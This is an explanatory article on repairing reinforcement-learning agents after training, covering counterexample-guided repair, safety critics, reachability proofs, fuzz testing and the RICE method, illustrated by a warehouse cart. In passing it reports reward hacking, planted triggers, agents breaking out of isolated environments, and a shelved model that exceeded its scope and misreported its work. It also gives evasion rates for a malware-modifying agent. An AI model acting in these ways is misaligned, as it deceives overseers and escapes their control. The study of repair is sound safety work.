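# Repairing Reinforcement-Learning Agents After Their Main Training

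## What does it mean to repair a trained agent?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a numerical reward, and the training algorithm makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. Researchers use it to build game-playing programs, robot controllers and language models that operate software for people. An agent can finish this training with a high score and still have a fault. It may crash in rare conditions, or collect its reward in a way nobody intended.

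Repairing a trained agent means changing it after its main training to remove a fault while preserving its other abilities. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (Boetius and Leue, 2024) describes the task similarly, as modifying an unsafe policy to make it safe while keeping its returns high. Boetius and Leue want to avoid having to train the agent again.

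### States, actions and episodes

Imagine a cart that learns, in simulation, to carry parcels from a shelf to a packing desk. Its state at any moment is everything that bears on what happens next: where it stands, whether it holds a parcel, where the obstacles are. An action is a single choice, such as moving one square or putting the parcel down. Suppose the reward is +10 for a delivery and −100 for a collision, and that either one ends the attempt. One attempt from start to finish is an episode, the sequence of states and actions in it is a trajectory, and the sum of its rewards is the return:

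G = R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

Here R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1, as in the calculations below, the return is the sum of the rewards.

The policy is the rule the cart uses to pick an action in each state. In most current agents it is a neural network. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ, which determine the probability π(a|s) of taking action a in state s. The same terms apply to a language-model agent. The state is the text so far, including the user's request and any tool output, an action is the next piece of text or the next command, and the reward may be a score from an automatic check at the end of the task.

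Many standard algorithms, including Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO), learn on-policy, meaning they learn only from attempts the current policy produces. The cart runs a batch of episodes. The algorithm then makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely and the others less likely, discards the batch, and collects a new one with the updated policy. If the cart never tries to steer around an obstacle, no batch contains a return that would favour doing so.

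### How a good average hides a fault

The state visitation distribution is the record of how often a policy reaches each state. For episodes of T steps,

d_π(s) = (1/T) · Σ P(s_t = s | π), summed over t = 0, 1, …, T − 1,

where P(s_t = s | π) is the probability that an agent following policy π is in state s at step t. The values over all states add up to 1, so d_π(s) is the share of its time that the agent spends in s.

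This share governs how much a state counts in training. A standard result, the policy gradient theorem, gives the direction in which to move the parameters to raise the expected return J:

∇J(θ) ∝ Σ_s d_π(s) · Σ_a Q_π(s, a) · ∇π_θ(a|s)

Q_π(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy afterward. Each state's contribution is multiplied by d_π(s). A state with a tiny d_π(s) is under-visited, and the agent's behavior there comes mostly from whatever the network learned in other states.

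Now suppose a fallen pallet blocks the cart's aisle in 1 of every 10,000 episodes, and the cart drives into it each time. If an episode lasts 50 steps and the cart spends one of them facing the pallet, that state's share of all steps is 2 in a million. The average return is (9,999 × 10 − 100) / 10,000 = 9.989, against 10 for a cart without the fault. A test of 1,000 episodes has about a 90% chance of including no pallet, in which case the developer will record a perfect score. A fleet that makes 100,000 trips a day will still have about ten collisions a day.

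In Boetius and Leue's formal problem, the policy should maximise the expected return, an average over starting states, while keeping the trajectory from every starting state within a set of safe states. If the trajectory from even one starting state leaves that set, the policy violates the condition, however high its expected return. They call such a starting state a counterexample. The term also refers more loosely to any concrete state or trajectory in which an agent violates a stated requirement.

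The pallet is so rare that a repair run, like a test, can miss it. In a million training episodes the cart meets the pallet about 100 times. In a repair run of 20,000 ordinary episodes it meets the pallet about twice, and there is a 13.5 per cent chance (e⁻²) that it never does. If the cart also brakes in front of the pallet only once in 100 encounters, the main training contained about one example of the right action, and the repair run has roughly a 2 per cent chance of containing any. Crashes still push the policy away from driving on, but two crashes in 20,000 episodes have only a weak effect. Developers can make encounters more frequent by giving the agent extra reward for reaching new states or by starting episodes in front of the pallet.

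Sometimes a fault makes the situations that expose it more common, so ordinary training can repair it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that earns reward by chopping trees on a grid, where trees grow back faster when more of them are left. At first the agent acted at random, rarely chopped anything, and usually had ten trees around it. As it grew competent, it stripped most of its grids bare and earned almost no reward for a long period. Then it learned to leave the trees alone when few remained, and reward recovered. The visitation distribution had changed with the policy, so the agent now saw scarce trees often enough for ordinary training to correct its behavior. In other runs, the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, and the agent drove the trees extinct and could not recover. Ordinary training would not repair the cart in the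 same way, because crashing into pallets does not make pallets more common.

### Five kinds of failure

How to repair a fault depends largely on whether further training would reach the situations where the fault appears and whether the reward would then change the policy in the right direction.

In the pallet example, the reward is sound, but the agent takes an unsafe action in a state it rarely visited during training. Once it visits that state often enough, ordinary training has data it can use to correct the action.

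An agent can plateau in a poor strategy without any rare event. Suppose the cart has learned to go the long way round the building, and its reward also includes a small penalty for each step. A shorter route leads through a narrow gap, where the cart crashes without practice. Each early attempt at the gap lowers the return, so the algorithm makes such attempts rarer, and the policy settles on the detour. The score stops rising, though nothing looks broken. Even a cart that starts every episode at the gap may learn only to turn back, unless some of its attempts get through.

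An agent may also have learned a wrong goal that fitted the training conditions. Shah and colleagues built a small demonstration called Monster Gridworld, in which the agent sees the whole of a two-dimensional grid. It gains 1 for each apple it collects and loses 1 each time a monster runs into it. Shields earn nothing, but if a monster hits an agent carrying one, monster and shield both vanish. The best policy is to collect shields while monsters are present and apples once they are gone. One agent trained on episodes of only 25 steps, during which monsters are almost always present, so an agent can do well whether it always prefers shields or prefers them only when monsters are present. The researchers then tested the agent on episodes of 200 steps. Trained agents often destroy every monster after the first 25 steps or so, but this one capably kept collecting shields at the expense of apples.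 It did shift somewhat towards apples, so its behaviour lay between the two preferences.

The reward was correct. The agent never earned anything for a shield, and it ate enough apples in training to show which items earned reward. An agent trained on 100-step episodes encountered grids without monsters and behaved almost identically to one trained on the full 200 steps. Once the monsters were gone, both picked up shields about as often as an agent acting at random. Wider experience in training therefore prevents this fault. These results don't show whether it also repairs an agent that already has the fault, because the 100-step agent was trained separately from the 25-step agent.

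Shah and colleagues' definition gives some reason to hope that a wrong goal can be repaired, because it requires the agent to still have the capabilities that the intended goal needs. They count a capability as present if tuning can bring it out quickly compared with learning the task from scratch. An agent that merely breaks down doesn't meet the definition. They illustrate this with an agent in a simulated 3D world that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the expert with a guide that took the wrong order, it navigated well but followed the guide, losing reward at sphere after sphere although it could observe those losses. Getting stuck lost it little reward by comparison. Language models can fail in the same way. The researchers list InstructGPT, which OpenAI meant to be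 helpful, truthful and harmless, but whose behaviour fitted the goal of being informative even when the information was harmful.

Someone who can tamper with the training data or the reward can plant a trigger by teaching the agent to respond to a chosen signal. For instance, the cart might learn to leave through the loading door whenever a certain sticker is on the floor, but behave perfectly without the sticker. The cart never visits the triggering state in clean training, so it would not encounter that state in a longer run of the same training either.

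Reward hacking, where an agent exploits a flaw in its reward, poses the opposite problem because the agent repeats the faulty behaviour constantly and each repetition strengthens it. Suppose the warehouse cart earns a reward each time a scanner at the desk registers a parcel, and it learns to pass one parcel back and forth under the scanner. More training on the same reward makes this cart worse, whereas the shield-collecting agent needs only training in the right situations with the reward it already had.

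### What a developer can do about a fault

Withholding the agent is the safest option, but it gives up all the benefits of using it. It also takes time. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company's stricter requirements slow its releases. Rolling back to an earlier version is quick, but it discards every improvement made since and helps only if the earlier version lacks the fault.

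Retraining from scratch repeats all of the original computation and doesn't guarantee a better agent. Shah and colleagues point out that two sets of parameters can perform equally well in training but very differently outside it, and that which set a training run finds depends partly on chance, including the network's random starting parameters. A developer who retrains therefore has to change something about the training, such as the length of the episodes, and know what to change.

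Fine-tuning, the main form of repair, continues training from the existing parameters, usually for a small fraction of the length of the original run. Its effects are uncertain because the same parameters determine the agent's actions in every state, so an update that makes the cart brake for pallets can also change how it takes corners.

A runtime safeguard adds a check around the policy without changing it, such as a separate program that stops the cart when a sensor detects something ahead. The fault is still in the policy, so the check has to work for as long as the agent is in use. It will also miss some dangers and block some harmless actions. OpenAI uses several layers of protection so that it does not depend on any single one. In July 2026, its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and OpenAI concluded from the incident that isolated computing environments alone cannot be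 relied on to contain highly capable models.

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what work it had done. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that, when OpenAI shelved the model, it planned to keep the same base model, look for the root cause and use reinforcement learning that rewards the correct behaviour. This plan does not establish how OpenAI actually trained GPT-6.2 Astra. In a passage of its safety report quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI finds the new model similar to the older GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting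 its work.

### Four tests of a repair

A repair has to remove the fault, and the repaired agent has to be compared with the faulty one. Testing the repair of a rare fault means starting episodes in the situation where the fault occurs. If the cart faces the pallet 300 times and never crashes, the developer can be about 95 per cent confident that its crash rate there is below 1 per cent. In ordinary testing, the cart would need about three million episodes to face the pallet that many times.

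A repair must preserve the agent's other abilities. A cart could avoid hitting pallets by never moving, which is why Boetius and Leue include high returns in their definition of repair. Fixing a fault and preserving other abilities can conflict in practice. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, describes a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and avoiding "laziness", or giving up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness.

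The repair has to work on variants that were not used to make it. A cart that has practised with one pallet in one aisle may have learned to brake only at that spot. The developer has to reserve some cases for testing only, perhaps a pallet in another aisle or a ladder in place of the pallet. Boetius and Leue require safety from every starting state, but the step of their method that changes the policy enforces it only for the counterexamples found so far. Each change therefore has to be followed by a new search for counterexamples.

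Later training must not undo the repair. Developers go on training agents for new tasks, and each stage moves the parameters that hold the correction. Persistence measures how much of the gain is left:

persistence = (fault rate before the repair − fault rate after the later training) / (fault rate before the repair − fault rate just after the repair)

Suppose the cart crashed in 90 per cent of its encounters with the pallet before the repair, 10 per cent just after it, and 50 per cent after learning the layout of a second warehouse. Persistence is then 40/80, or one half, because 40 points of the original 80-point improvement remain. If that later stage had consisted of 20,000 ordinary episodes with pallets as rare as before, the cart would have encountered about two pallets, too few for the reward to do much to preserve the correction.

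## How are failures found and trained out?

Since fine-tuning that stops one failure can cause another, researchers alternate between testing an agent and training it. This procedure, counterexample-guided repair, has five steps:

1. State the requirement in a form that a program can check, such as "the cart never touches an obstacle".
2. Search for situations in which the agent violates it.
3. Add these to a collection of counterexamples, and change the policy until it behaves safely on the whole collection.
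4. Search again, since the new policy may fail somewhere else.
5. Stop when a search finds no violation.

The collection keeps the old counterexamples alongside the new ones, so that a later change does not bring back an earlier failure.

Boetius and Leue write the third step as a constrained optimisation problem:

maximise over θ: E[G(τ(s₀, π_θ))]

subject to: τ(s₀, π_θ) stays within C for every s₀ in S^c

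Here τ(s₀, π_θ) is the policy's trajectory from starting state s₀, G is the trajectory's return, C is the set of safe states, and S^c is the collection of counterexamples. Maximising the expected return helps preserve the policy's performance on its ordinary task.

A developer who no longer has the original reward can look for the smallest change in behaviour instead:

minimise over θ: E[‖π_θ(s) − π_old(s)‖²], subject to the same constraint

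The two versions can give different repairs. Under the first, the warehouse cart might switch to another aisle for every delivery if doing so didn't reduce its return. Under the second, it would keep to its old route except where it has to act differently.

Many methods replace the constraint with a penalty. *It's Not Just More Demos* (2026), which concerns robot policies trained by imitating demonstrations, minimises the error on the original demonstrations plus λ times the error on selected repair examples. Minimising a weighted sum like this can leave a repair example wrong if correcting it would raise the error on other examples too much, so the developer still has to check the collected cases.

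### Searching for violations

A search works better with a score than with a pass or fail, because a score shows which of two safe runs came closer to failing. In *Counterexample Guided RL Policy Refinement Using Bayesian Optimization*, Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta (2021) turn each requirement into a score and search for runs that score below zero. In one example, a lunar lander less than 5 metres from the ground must not have an angle below −0.5. They add (height − 5) to (angle + 0.5) and look for low totals. A lander 1 metre up at an angle of −0.8 scores −4.3.

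A level lander at the same height obeys the rule but still scores −3.5. Using the larger of the two terms as the score would avoid this, because the larger term is negative only when the lander is both low and tilted.

Their search varies conditions that the developer is unsure of. For the cart-pole task, in which a moving cart balances a pole, these are the starting state, the mass, the length of the pole and the strength of the push. Each trial runs the policy for one episode under one setting p and records the score f(p). A Gaussian process, a statistical model fitted to the trials so far, then gives a predicted score and an uncertainty for every untried setting. The next trial uses the setting with the highest expected improvement,

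EI(p) = E[max(0, f* − f(p))],

where f* is the lowest score so far. This favours settings that look dangerous and settings about which the model knows little. The technique, Bayesian optimisation, normally looks for a single worst case. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta remove the area around each failure from the search so that the next trials find different ones.

Searches of 200 trials each found an average of 174 failures in a cart-pole policy that had already converged to a high return. These counts are a poor guide to how often the agent would fail in use, because the search is designed to seek out failures. The method also needs a score that changes smoothly, and it cannot handle requirements about the order of events.

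Reachability analysis replaces individual trials with a calculation over whole regions of states. *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis* (Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2021) applies it to networks of ReLU neurons, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input through unchanged. As long as no neuron switches between the two, the network is a linear function. The algorithm passes a region of states through the network layer by layer and splits the region wherever a neuron would switch. At the output, it checks which pieces overlap the forbidden actions and traces those pieces back to the states they came from. This gives the exact set of states in which the policy takes a forbidden action, including states that no test has visited.

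The number of pieces can double with every neuron. Yang and colleagues' rocket-landing controller has only 100 hidden neurons but could have up to 2¹⁰⁰ pieces, or about 10³⁰. They use a faster, approximate check to discard clearly safe regions, which made the analysis 4.7 times faster on average. The analysis still needed 13 to 17 gigabytes of memory, and they say larger networks with many inputs, such as image classifiers, remain challenging.

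Neither method shows the developer what the agent should have done. In *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data*, Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues (2024) obtain both the failures and the correct behaviour from one search. Their main example is the video game Super Mario Bros. A simple program plays the level by trying actions in turn. Whenever Mario dies, it backs up to a boundary state, which is close to danger but still allows an escape, and tries something else. To test an agent, the researchers replay the recorded actions up to a boundary state, hand over control, and see whether the agent survives a set number of steps. They replace 1 per cent of its actions with random ones to check that a small slip does not kill it.

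A genetic algorithm then produces many different ways through the level. It starts from the program's first successful run, changes and recombines the action sequences, and favours those that earn high reward or reach new states. With 100 sequences over 50 generations, this takes 5,000 episodes. The successful runs pass near the places where the agent fails, so they contain examples of how to get through. The search needs no mathematical model of the game, but it must be able to replay a situation any number of times.

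Developers can also find failures by training a second agent to beat the first, as in repeated rounds of attack and defence in Go.

### Changing the policy

The most direct way to use a counterexample is to start training episodes from it. Yang and colleagues start an episode at each corner of each unsafe region. Whenever the agent takes a forbidden action, it receives a penalty of −30, equal to the worst reward in its original training. They train with Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), an algorithm that learns from stored experience, and mix the new episodes with episodes from the original training. They then recompute the unsafe regions and repeat the process until none remains and the average return is no more than 20 per cent below the original.

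This solves the rarity problem, since every repair episode begins where the fault occurs. The agent still has to discover a better action by itself, which is easier when it is choosing which way a rocket should thrust than when it needs a long sequence of correct moves.

Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta divide the work between two policies. They find the first unsafe state in each failed trajectory and train a separate corrective policy, π_c, from the states just before it. Its reward includes a penalty for breaking the requirement. They then use its successful trajectories to update the original policy with a modified form of PPO. For a corrective action a in state s, the update increases

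min(r, 1 + ε), where r = π(a|s) / π_c(a|s)

and π is the policy under repair. The update raises the probability of the corrective action until it slightly exceeds the probability that π_c gives it.

In ordinary PPO, the denominator of r is the policy before the update, so the limit on r discourages large changes. Here the denominator is the corrective policy, so the same limit does not keep π near its old behaviour. The small number of updates limits the change, as does using only states from the failed trajectories. The formula does not protect the agent's behaviour in other states.

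Tappler and colleagues train the faulty agent on demonstrations, which are the parts of the successful runs near each failed test. They keep these in a permanent store and the agent's own recent experience in a second one. Training starts with only the agent's experience, and the share of demonstrations rises gradually to one half to avoid an abrupt change in the training data. The loss function raises the estimated value of the demonstrated action above those of the alternatives. The agent then returns to playing the game, with demonstrations still making up half of each training batch.

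A safety controller can also supply the correct actions. *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2020) uses one that contains a model of how the system moves. Each time the policy proposes an action, the controller checks whether some sequence of later actions would keep the system safe. If none exists, it substitutes its own action. A developer could leave this controller running permanently and not change the policy, but it is slow. In the paper's driving simulation, the car needed a new command every 0.03 seconds. The controller took an average of 0.39 seconds to compute one, while the policy, a neural network, took 0.0003 seconds.

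The simple way to build the controller's corrections into the policy is to run the two together, record the resulting actions, and train the policy to copy them. The researchers repeat this until the controller no longer intervenes. The copied behaviour can be poor, however, because the controller selects actions only for safety, not for how well the agent does its task. It may intervene late and often, which makes a car swerve back and forth.

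Zhou and colleagues therefore add a second stage. They adjust the repaired policy's safe trajectories towards what the original policy would have done, as far as the safety limits allow. They then train the network on the adjusted trajectories, remove any new interventions, and repeat until the policy stops getting closer to the original.

### Why a safety critic needs repair too

All these methods have to judge whether a changed policy is safe, and a single state is not enough to tell. Suppose the cart's safety score c(s) is its distance from the nearest obstacle minus 0.2 metres. Five metres from the pallet, the score is a comfortable 4.8. If the policy then drives into the pallet, the distance falls to zero and the score to −0.2. The safety value of the earlier state takes account of this by using the worst score on the way:

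V(s) = min c(s_t), over t = 0, 1, …, T,

where s₀ = s and the agent follows its policy from there. A starting state is a counterexample when V is negative.

Calculating V exactly means simulating an episode from every starting state each time the parameters change. Using it to guide training is even harder, because each action affects all later states and the effects multiply. If every step enlarges a small change by 50%, 50 steps enlarge it by a factor of about 600 million, which makes the gradients useless.

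A safety critic is a second network that learns to estimate V from recorded safe and unsafe trajectories. Boetius and Leue require the critic's estimate Ṽ(s₀) to be at least zero for every collected counterexample, instead of constraining the whole trajectory. A training algorithm can check this condition without a simulation.

The critic can be wrong, and its errors matter most in the rare states that need repair. Suppose it has seen few pallets and gives the cart's position in front of one a score of +1. The condition already holds, so the repair has no reason to change the policy, and the cart goes on crashing. Boetius and Leue therefore correct the critic first:

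minimise J(Ṽ), subject to: Ṽ(s₀) < 0 for every s₀ in S^c with V(s₀) < 0,

where J is the critic's ordinary training loss. In other words, the critic must give a negative score to every collected state from which the current policy really fails. The algorithm then updates the policy against the corrected critic, checks the counterexamples by simulation, and repeats both updates if any remain.

This alternation can get stuck in a cycle. After the first update, the policy no longer makes its original mistake, so the next correction of the critic does not include that mistake. If the critic forgets it, the policy can return to its original parameters and satisfy the critic again. To prevent this, Boetius and Leue keep the earlier unsafe trajectories in the critic's training data.

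Their paper is a proposal without experiments. It also leaves a practical gap, because the critic takes only the state as input. Its score would have to depend on the policy's actions to indicate how the policy should change. The critic could, for instance, take the action as a second input.

### What the repairs achieved

In most of the experiments, repair removed all or nearly all of the violations the researchers tested for, but they measured its effect on performance less consistently.

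| Work | Task | Violations before | Violations after | Effect on performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta | Cart-pole | 174 per search | 0 | Return after repair not reported |
| Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta | Pendulum | 80 per search | 0 in the text, 89 in the results table | Return after repair not reported |
| Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta | Two-legged walker | 41 per search | 0 | Return after repair not reported |
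| Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta | Lunar lander | 41 per search | 0 | Return after repair not reported |
| Yang and colleagues | Rocket lander | All 3 agents unsafe | None in 15 repairs | Return changed by −16.5% to +8.8% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Mountain car | All plotted runs too fast at the summit | None | 84.9 steps to the summit, up from 83.8 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Driving over ice | Car stays outside its lane | Car returns to its lane | Average speed 7.9 m/s, down from 8.0 |
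| Tappler and colleagues | Super Mario, level 3 | Shown only in a chart | Close to zero | Return rose after the second round |
| Tappler and colleagues | Super Mario, level 4 | Shown only in a chart | One test failed in 3 of 5 runs | Return was already high |

The rocket lander has the clearest record. Return rose in 11 of the 15 repairs and fell in 4, and each repair took 5 to 44 minutes. The 20 per cent limit on lost return was a condition for stopping, so the procedure could not have produced a larger loss. Repairing the agent to follow one of the two safety rules sometimes made it break the other, because the rules apply to neighbouring states and require opposite actions. Yang and colleagues saw no such interference when they repaired 11 aircraft collision-avoidance networks that were trained on labelled data and whose rules apply to widely separated states.

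It is unknown whether repair made Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta's agents perform worse. They report a distance between the states visited before and after repair, which does not show whether the agent still does its job well. The pendulum result is also uncertain, because they write that no failures remained but their table lists 89.

Their comparisons with retraining are more informative. On the two-legged walker, a policy trained from scratch on both ordinary and failed trajectories took 8 million steps and still had 41 failures. The repair took 2.82 million steps, nearly all of them for the corrective policy, and left no failures. A policy trained only on failed trajectories never learned the original agent's ordinary behaviour and had 145 failures, more than the original agent.

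Zhou and colleagues' results show what the second stage of their method adds. In the mountain car task, an underpowered car must reach a summit without exceeding a speed limit there. The original policy, trained with PPO, took 83.8 steps on average. A policy that only copied the safety controller took 89.3, while one that stayed close to the original policy took 84.9. The difference was larger in a driving task, although that policy was trained by imitating a human driver and so provides only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning. After hitting ice, the car that copied the controller slowed to 2.4 metres per second, compared with 5.2 for the car that stayed close to the original policy. When the researchers removed the ice, the first car still steered inwards at that spot and briefly crossed the lane boundary, while the second stayed in its lane.

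Longer ordinary training did not substitute for repair in Super Mario. Tappler and colleagues trained the faulty agents for another 15,000 episodes, as many as two rounds of repair and the search for demonstrations used together. Safety did not improve on level 3 and got worse on level 4. The first round of repair also made level 4 less safe overall, because it fixed most of the original failures but introduced others. The second round removed nearly all of them. Tappler and colleagues also repaired an agent in a grid of rooms with lava, where the failure rate fell to 0.62 per cent. Their text gives the earlier rate as 16 per cent, but the scale of their chart ends at 3 per cent, so the improvement was probably smaller than the text suggests.

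The level 4 result shows why the second search is necessary, and *AUTOREPAIR* (Lyu, Song and colleagues, 2023) provides further evidence. The researchers tried to repair six industrial controllers trained on labelled data, for cruise control, fuel injection and a water tank. For each unsafe run, they searched for a small change to the control signal that would have kept it safe, then retrained the controller on the corrected runs. They tried three rules for choosing among the possible corrections, producing 18 repaired controllers. On separate test runs, 6 of the 18 were less safe than the originals. One cruise controller fell from 97.4 per cent safe runs to 76.0 per cent, although every run added to its training data was safe. A different rule for choosing corrections raised the same controller to 97.9 per cent.

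### What "no violation found" proves

What it means for the loop to end without a counterexample depends on the search. Boetius and Leue distinguish a falsifier, which reports only real counterexamples but may miss some, from a verifier, which also finds a counterexample whenever the policy is unsafe. The policy therefore meets the requirement if a verifier finds nothing, but a falsifier's failure to find a counterexample shows only that this search did not succeed within its budget.

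Bayesian optimisation and search-based testing are falsifiers, meaning they can find failures but cannot prove that none exist. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta acknowledge that their method gives no formal guarantee. Their 200 trials also do not give a statistical limit on the failure rate, because the search selected them rather than sampling at random from the conditions of use.

Randomly sampled runs give an upper limit on how often a policy fails, though a small sample gives a weak one. Zhou and colleagues end a round of mountain car repair when the safety controller does not intervene in any of 20 runs. At 95 per cent confidence, the policy could still need an intervention in up to 14 per cent of runs.

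Tappler and colleagues ran into this problem on level 3. After the first repair, the agents passed almost every safety test but still earned little reward, because they were failing at a place none of the tests covered. The researchers used episode lengths to find that place and added demonstrations from the surrounding part of the level. The second repair raised the reward and kept the rate of failed tests low.

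Yang and colleagues' reachability analysis is a verifier, so it proves that their 15 repaired agents obey both rules. The proof covers only those rules. Under one of them, roughly, a rocket tilting and turning to the right must not fire its engines in a way that adds to the tilt. This restricts a single decision and does not guarantee a safe landing. The proof also covers a limited range of states. Where a quantity such as speed had no natural limit, the researchers used the range that the original agent had explored in training, so the proof would not cover a rocket that a gust had pushed beyond that range.

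A verifier does not guarantee that the loop will end either, because each round of training can create new violations.

In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) address both limits with ReachECO, a method that proves safety over whole trajectories and always finishes. They point out that the action to correct may come long before the accident. For example, a car close to an obstacle may already be going too fast to stop, so forbidding the final action would not help.

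ReachECO works on controllers that divide the possible states into a finite number of cells and take one fixed action in each. After each step, the algorithm calculates a region that is certain to contain every state the system could have reached. If a region contains an unsafe state, the algorithm looks for a different action in the cell that caused the problem. If none works, it goes back a step and looks for an action that leaves a safe path from there, which is now one step longer. Two failures can require different actions in the same cell, so the algorithm must find a set of changes that fixes all the failures together. It then changes only the affected cells and resumes checking from the earliest step they influence.

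This method edits the controller directly, without further training, so the actions in the cells it doesn't edit stay the same. Kresse and colleagues repaired unsafe controllers in three simulated control tasks. The method requires a controller made of cells and reliable bounds on how the physical system moves. Its regions also include states the system can't reach, so it may report danger where there is none. When it finds no repair, it returns "unknown", and the controller may or may not be safe.

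## What does exploration add to a repair?

When nobody can show an agent the right action, the agent has to discover it by trying alternatives. A developer can help by choosing where training episodes begin, or by giving extra reward for reaching states that are new to the agent.

A reset state is a state, other than the usual start, where a developer deliberately begins episodes. In 20,000 ordinary episodes, the warehouse cart encounters a fallen pallet about twice. If half of those episodes start in front of a pallet, it encounters one about 10,000 times. A cart that brakes once in 100 encounters would then produce about 100 examples of braking, while the ordinary run would probably produce none. If each pallet episode lasts one step and each ordinary episode lasts 50, the share of training steps spent in front of a pallet rises from 2 in a million to about 2 in 100.

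An exploration bonus changes what the agent does. It cannot make pallets fall more often, so it doesn't increase encounters that depend on chance alone. It is more useful when the agent could reach a state but has learned to avoid it, as with the cart that takes the long way round because its early attempts at the narrow gap ended in crashes. A bonus can also lead a cart that starts in front of a pallet to try something other than driving on.

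*RICE* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combines reset states with an exploration bonus to improve agents whose scores have stopped rising. The method trains a second network to find the steps on which an episode's outcome depends. It then starts some episodes at those steps and continues training with PPO, adding the bonus to the task reward.

### Finding the steps that matter

RICE chooses among the steps of an episode using a technique adapted from *StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023). *StateMask* illustrates the technique with the video game Pong. While the ball travels towards the opponent, the agent can move its paddle at random without affecting the score, but a random move just as the ball arrives will probably lose the point.

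StateMask trains a mask network that looks at each state and outputs m, which is 0 or 1. If m = 0, the agent takes its own action. If m = 1, a random action replaces it. The agent's policy stays fixed throughout. The mask network learns to randomise at least a set share of the steps while minimising

|η(masked agent) − η(original agent)|,

where η is the expected return. The critical steps are those that the mask network leaves alone.

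RICE uses a simpler objective. It maximises the masked agent's return, with a small extra reward α for every randomised step:

R(s, a) + α·m

Without the extra reward, the mask network could do well by never randomising anything. A state's importance is the probability that the mask network outputs 0 there. The version with the extra reward took 16.8 per cent less time to train than StateMask on average, and its explanations were about as accurate.

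The simplification assumes that, in every state, a random action is on average no better than the agent's own. A fault can break this assumption. The cart always drives into the pallet, so a random action has a higher expected return because it might be to brake. The simplified objective therefore favours randomising in front of the pallet, which would give that state a low importance score. RICE can still choose a useful state earlier in the same episode. In a driving simulation, it selected the moment a car crossed two lanes into the path of another vehicle. After the repair, the car took a different route and avoided the collision.

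Liu and Zhu (2025), in *UTILITY*, object that a state's influence on the return does not explain why an agent performs badly. A Pong agent that never misses still depends on its last move before the ball arrives. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation of RICE, since restarting from a critical state teaches the agent little if it already acts optimally there. Liu and Zhu instead measure how much better the agent could have done:

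l(s, a) = max Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a), with the maximum taken over all actions a′

Here Q is the expected return after an action if the agent then follows its old policy. If braking leads to a delivery worth 10 and driving on leads to a crash worth −100, then l = 110 for driving on. For a perfect move in Pong, l = 0. The method discourages the agent from repeating the actions with the largest values of l. This identifies mistakes directly, but it requires good estimates of Q for actions that the old policy rarely takes.

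### Mixing the starting points

RICE chooses a starting point at random each time. With probability β, it runs the old policy for an episode, finds the most important state in it, and restores the simulator to that state. Otherwise it uses an ordinary start. This gives the mixed start distribution

μ(s) = β · d_crit(s) + (1 − β) · ρ(s),

where d_crit is the distribution of critical states and ρ is the distribution of usual starting states.

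This procedure doesn't solve the pallet problem by itself, because the critical states come from ordinary episodes of the old policy. In 10,000 such episodes, the cart would meet a pallet about once. To get 10,000 visits, the developer has to supply the pallet state, for instance from a counterexample search. RICE is better suited to an agent that performs poorly in situations it meets often. Drawing only on failed episodes would narrow the choice of states somewhat. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an earlier method that takes episodes the agent lost, finds their critical steps, and tries random actions there.

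StateMask-R, the procedure used in the original StateMask work, starts every episode from a critical state. The agent can overfit, improving from those states without improving at the whole task. It no longer practises the opening part of the task, but updates for later states can still change how it acts in that part. It may then never reach the states it has practised.

Cheng and colleagues demonstrate this with an agent that modifies malicious files to test whether a detector still catches them. They tested each version in 500 runs:

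| Training | Starting point in the test | Files that evaded the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | Usual | 33.8% |
| Continued PPO training | Usual | 38.8% |
| Critical states only | Critical states | 50.8% |
| Critical states only | Usual | 36.2% |
| Mixed starts | Usual | 58.4% |
| Mixed starts and exploration bonus | Usual | 68.2% |

Training only from critical states looked successful when the agent was tested from those states, but from the usual start it did worse than continued PPO training. The agent's actions help explain why. The original agent used one of its 16 modifications almost every time. After training only from critical states, it used a different modification almost every time, even from the usual start. After training from a mix of both kinds of start, it used both modifications often.

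Mixing keeps ordinary episodes in the training data, but it also changes what the algorithm optimises. Suppose a more cautious cart would avoid every pallet but lose 1 point on each ordinary delivery. Avoiding a crash and completing the delivery is worth 110 points. With ordinary starts, that benefit averages only 0.011 points per episode, so caution lowers the average score. If half the episodes start at a pallet, the benefit averages 55 points and the loss half a point, so training strongly favours caution. A developer may want this for a dangerous fault, but has to measure how many points the cart loses on ordinary episodes.

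In RICE's experiments, starting 25 or 50 per cent of episodes from critical states generally worked best. Using only ordinary starts or only critical states gave poor results.

### Measuring novelty

In a small grid, a program can count how often an agent has visited each square. Counting doesn't work for camera images or robot joint angles, because the agent almost never sees exactly the same state twice. RICE instead uses random network distillation (RND), which uses prediction errors to estimate how new a state is to the agent.

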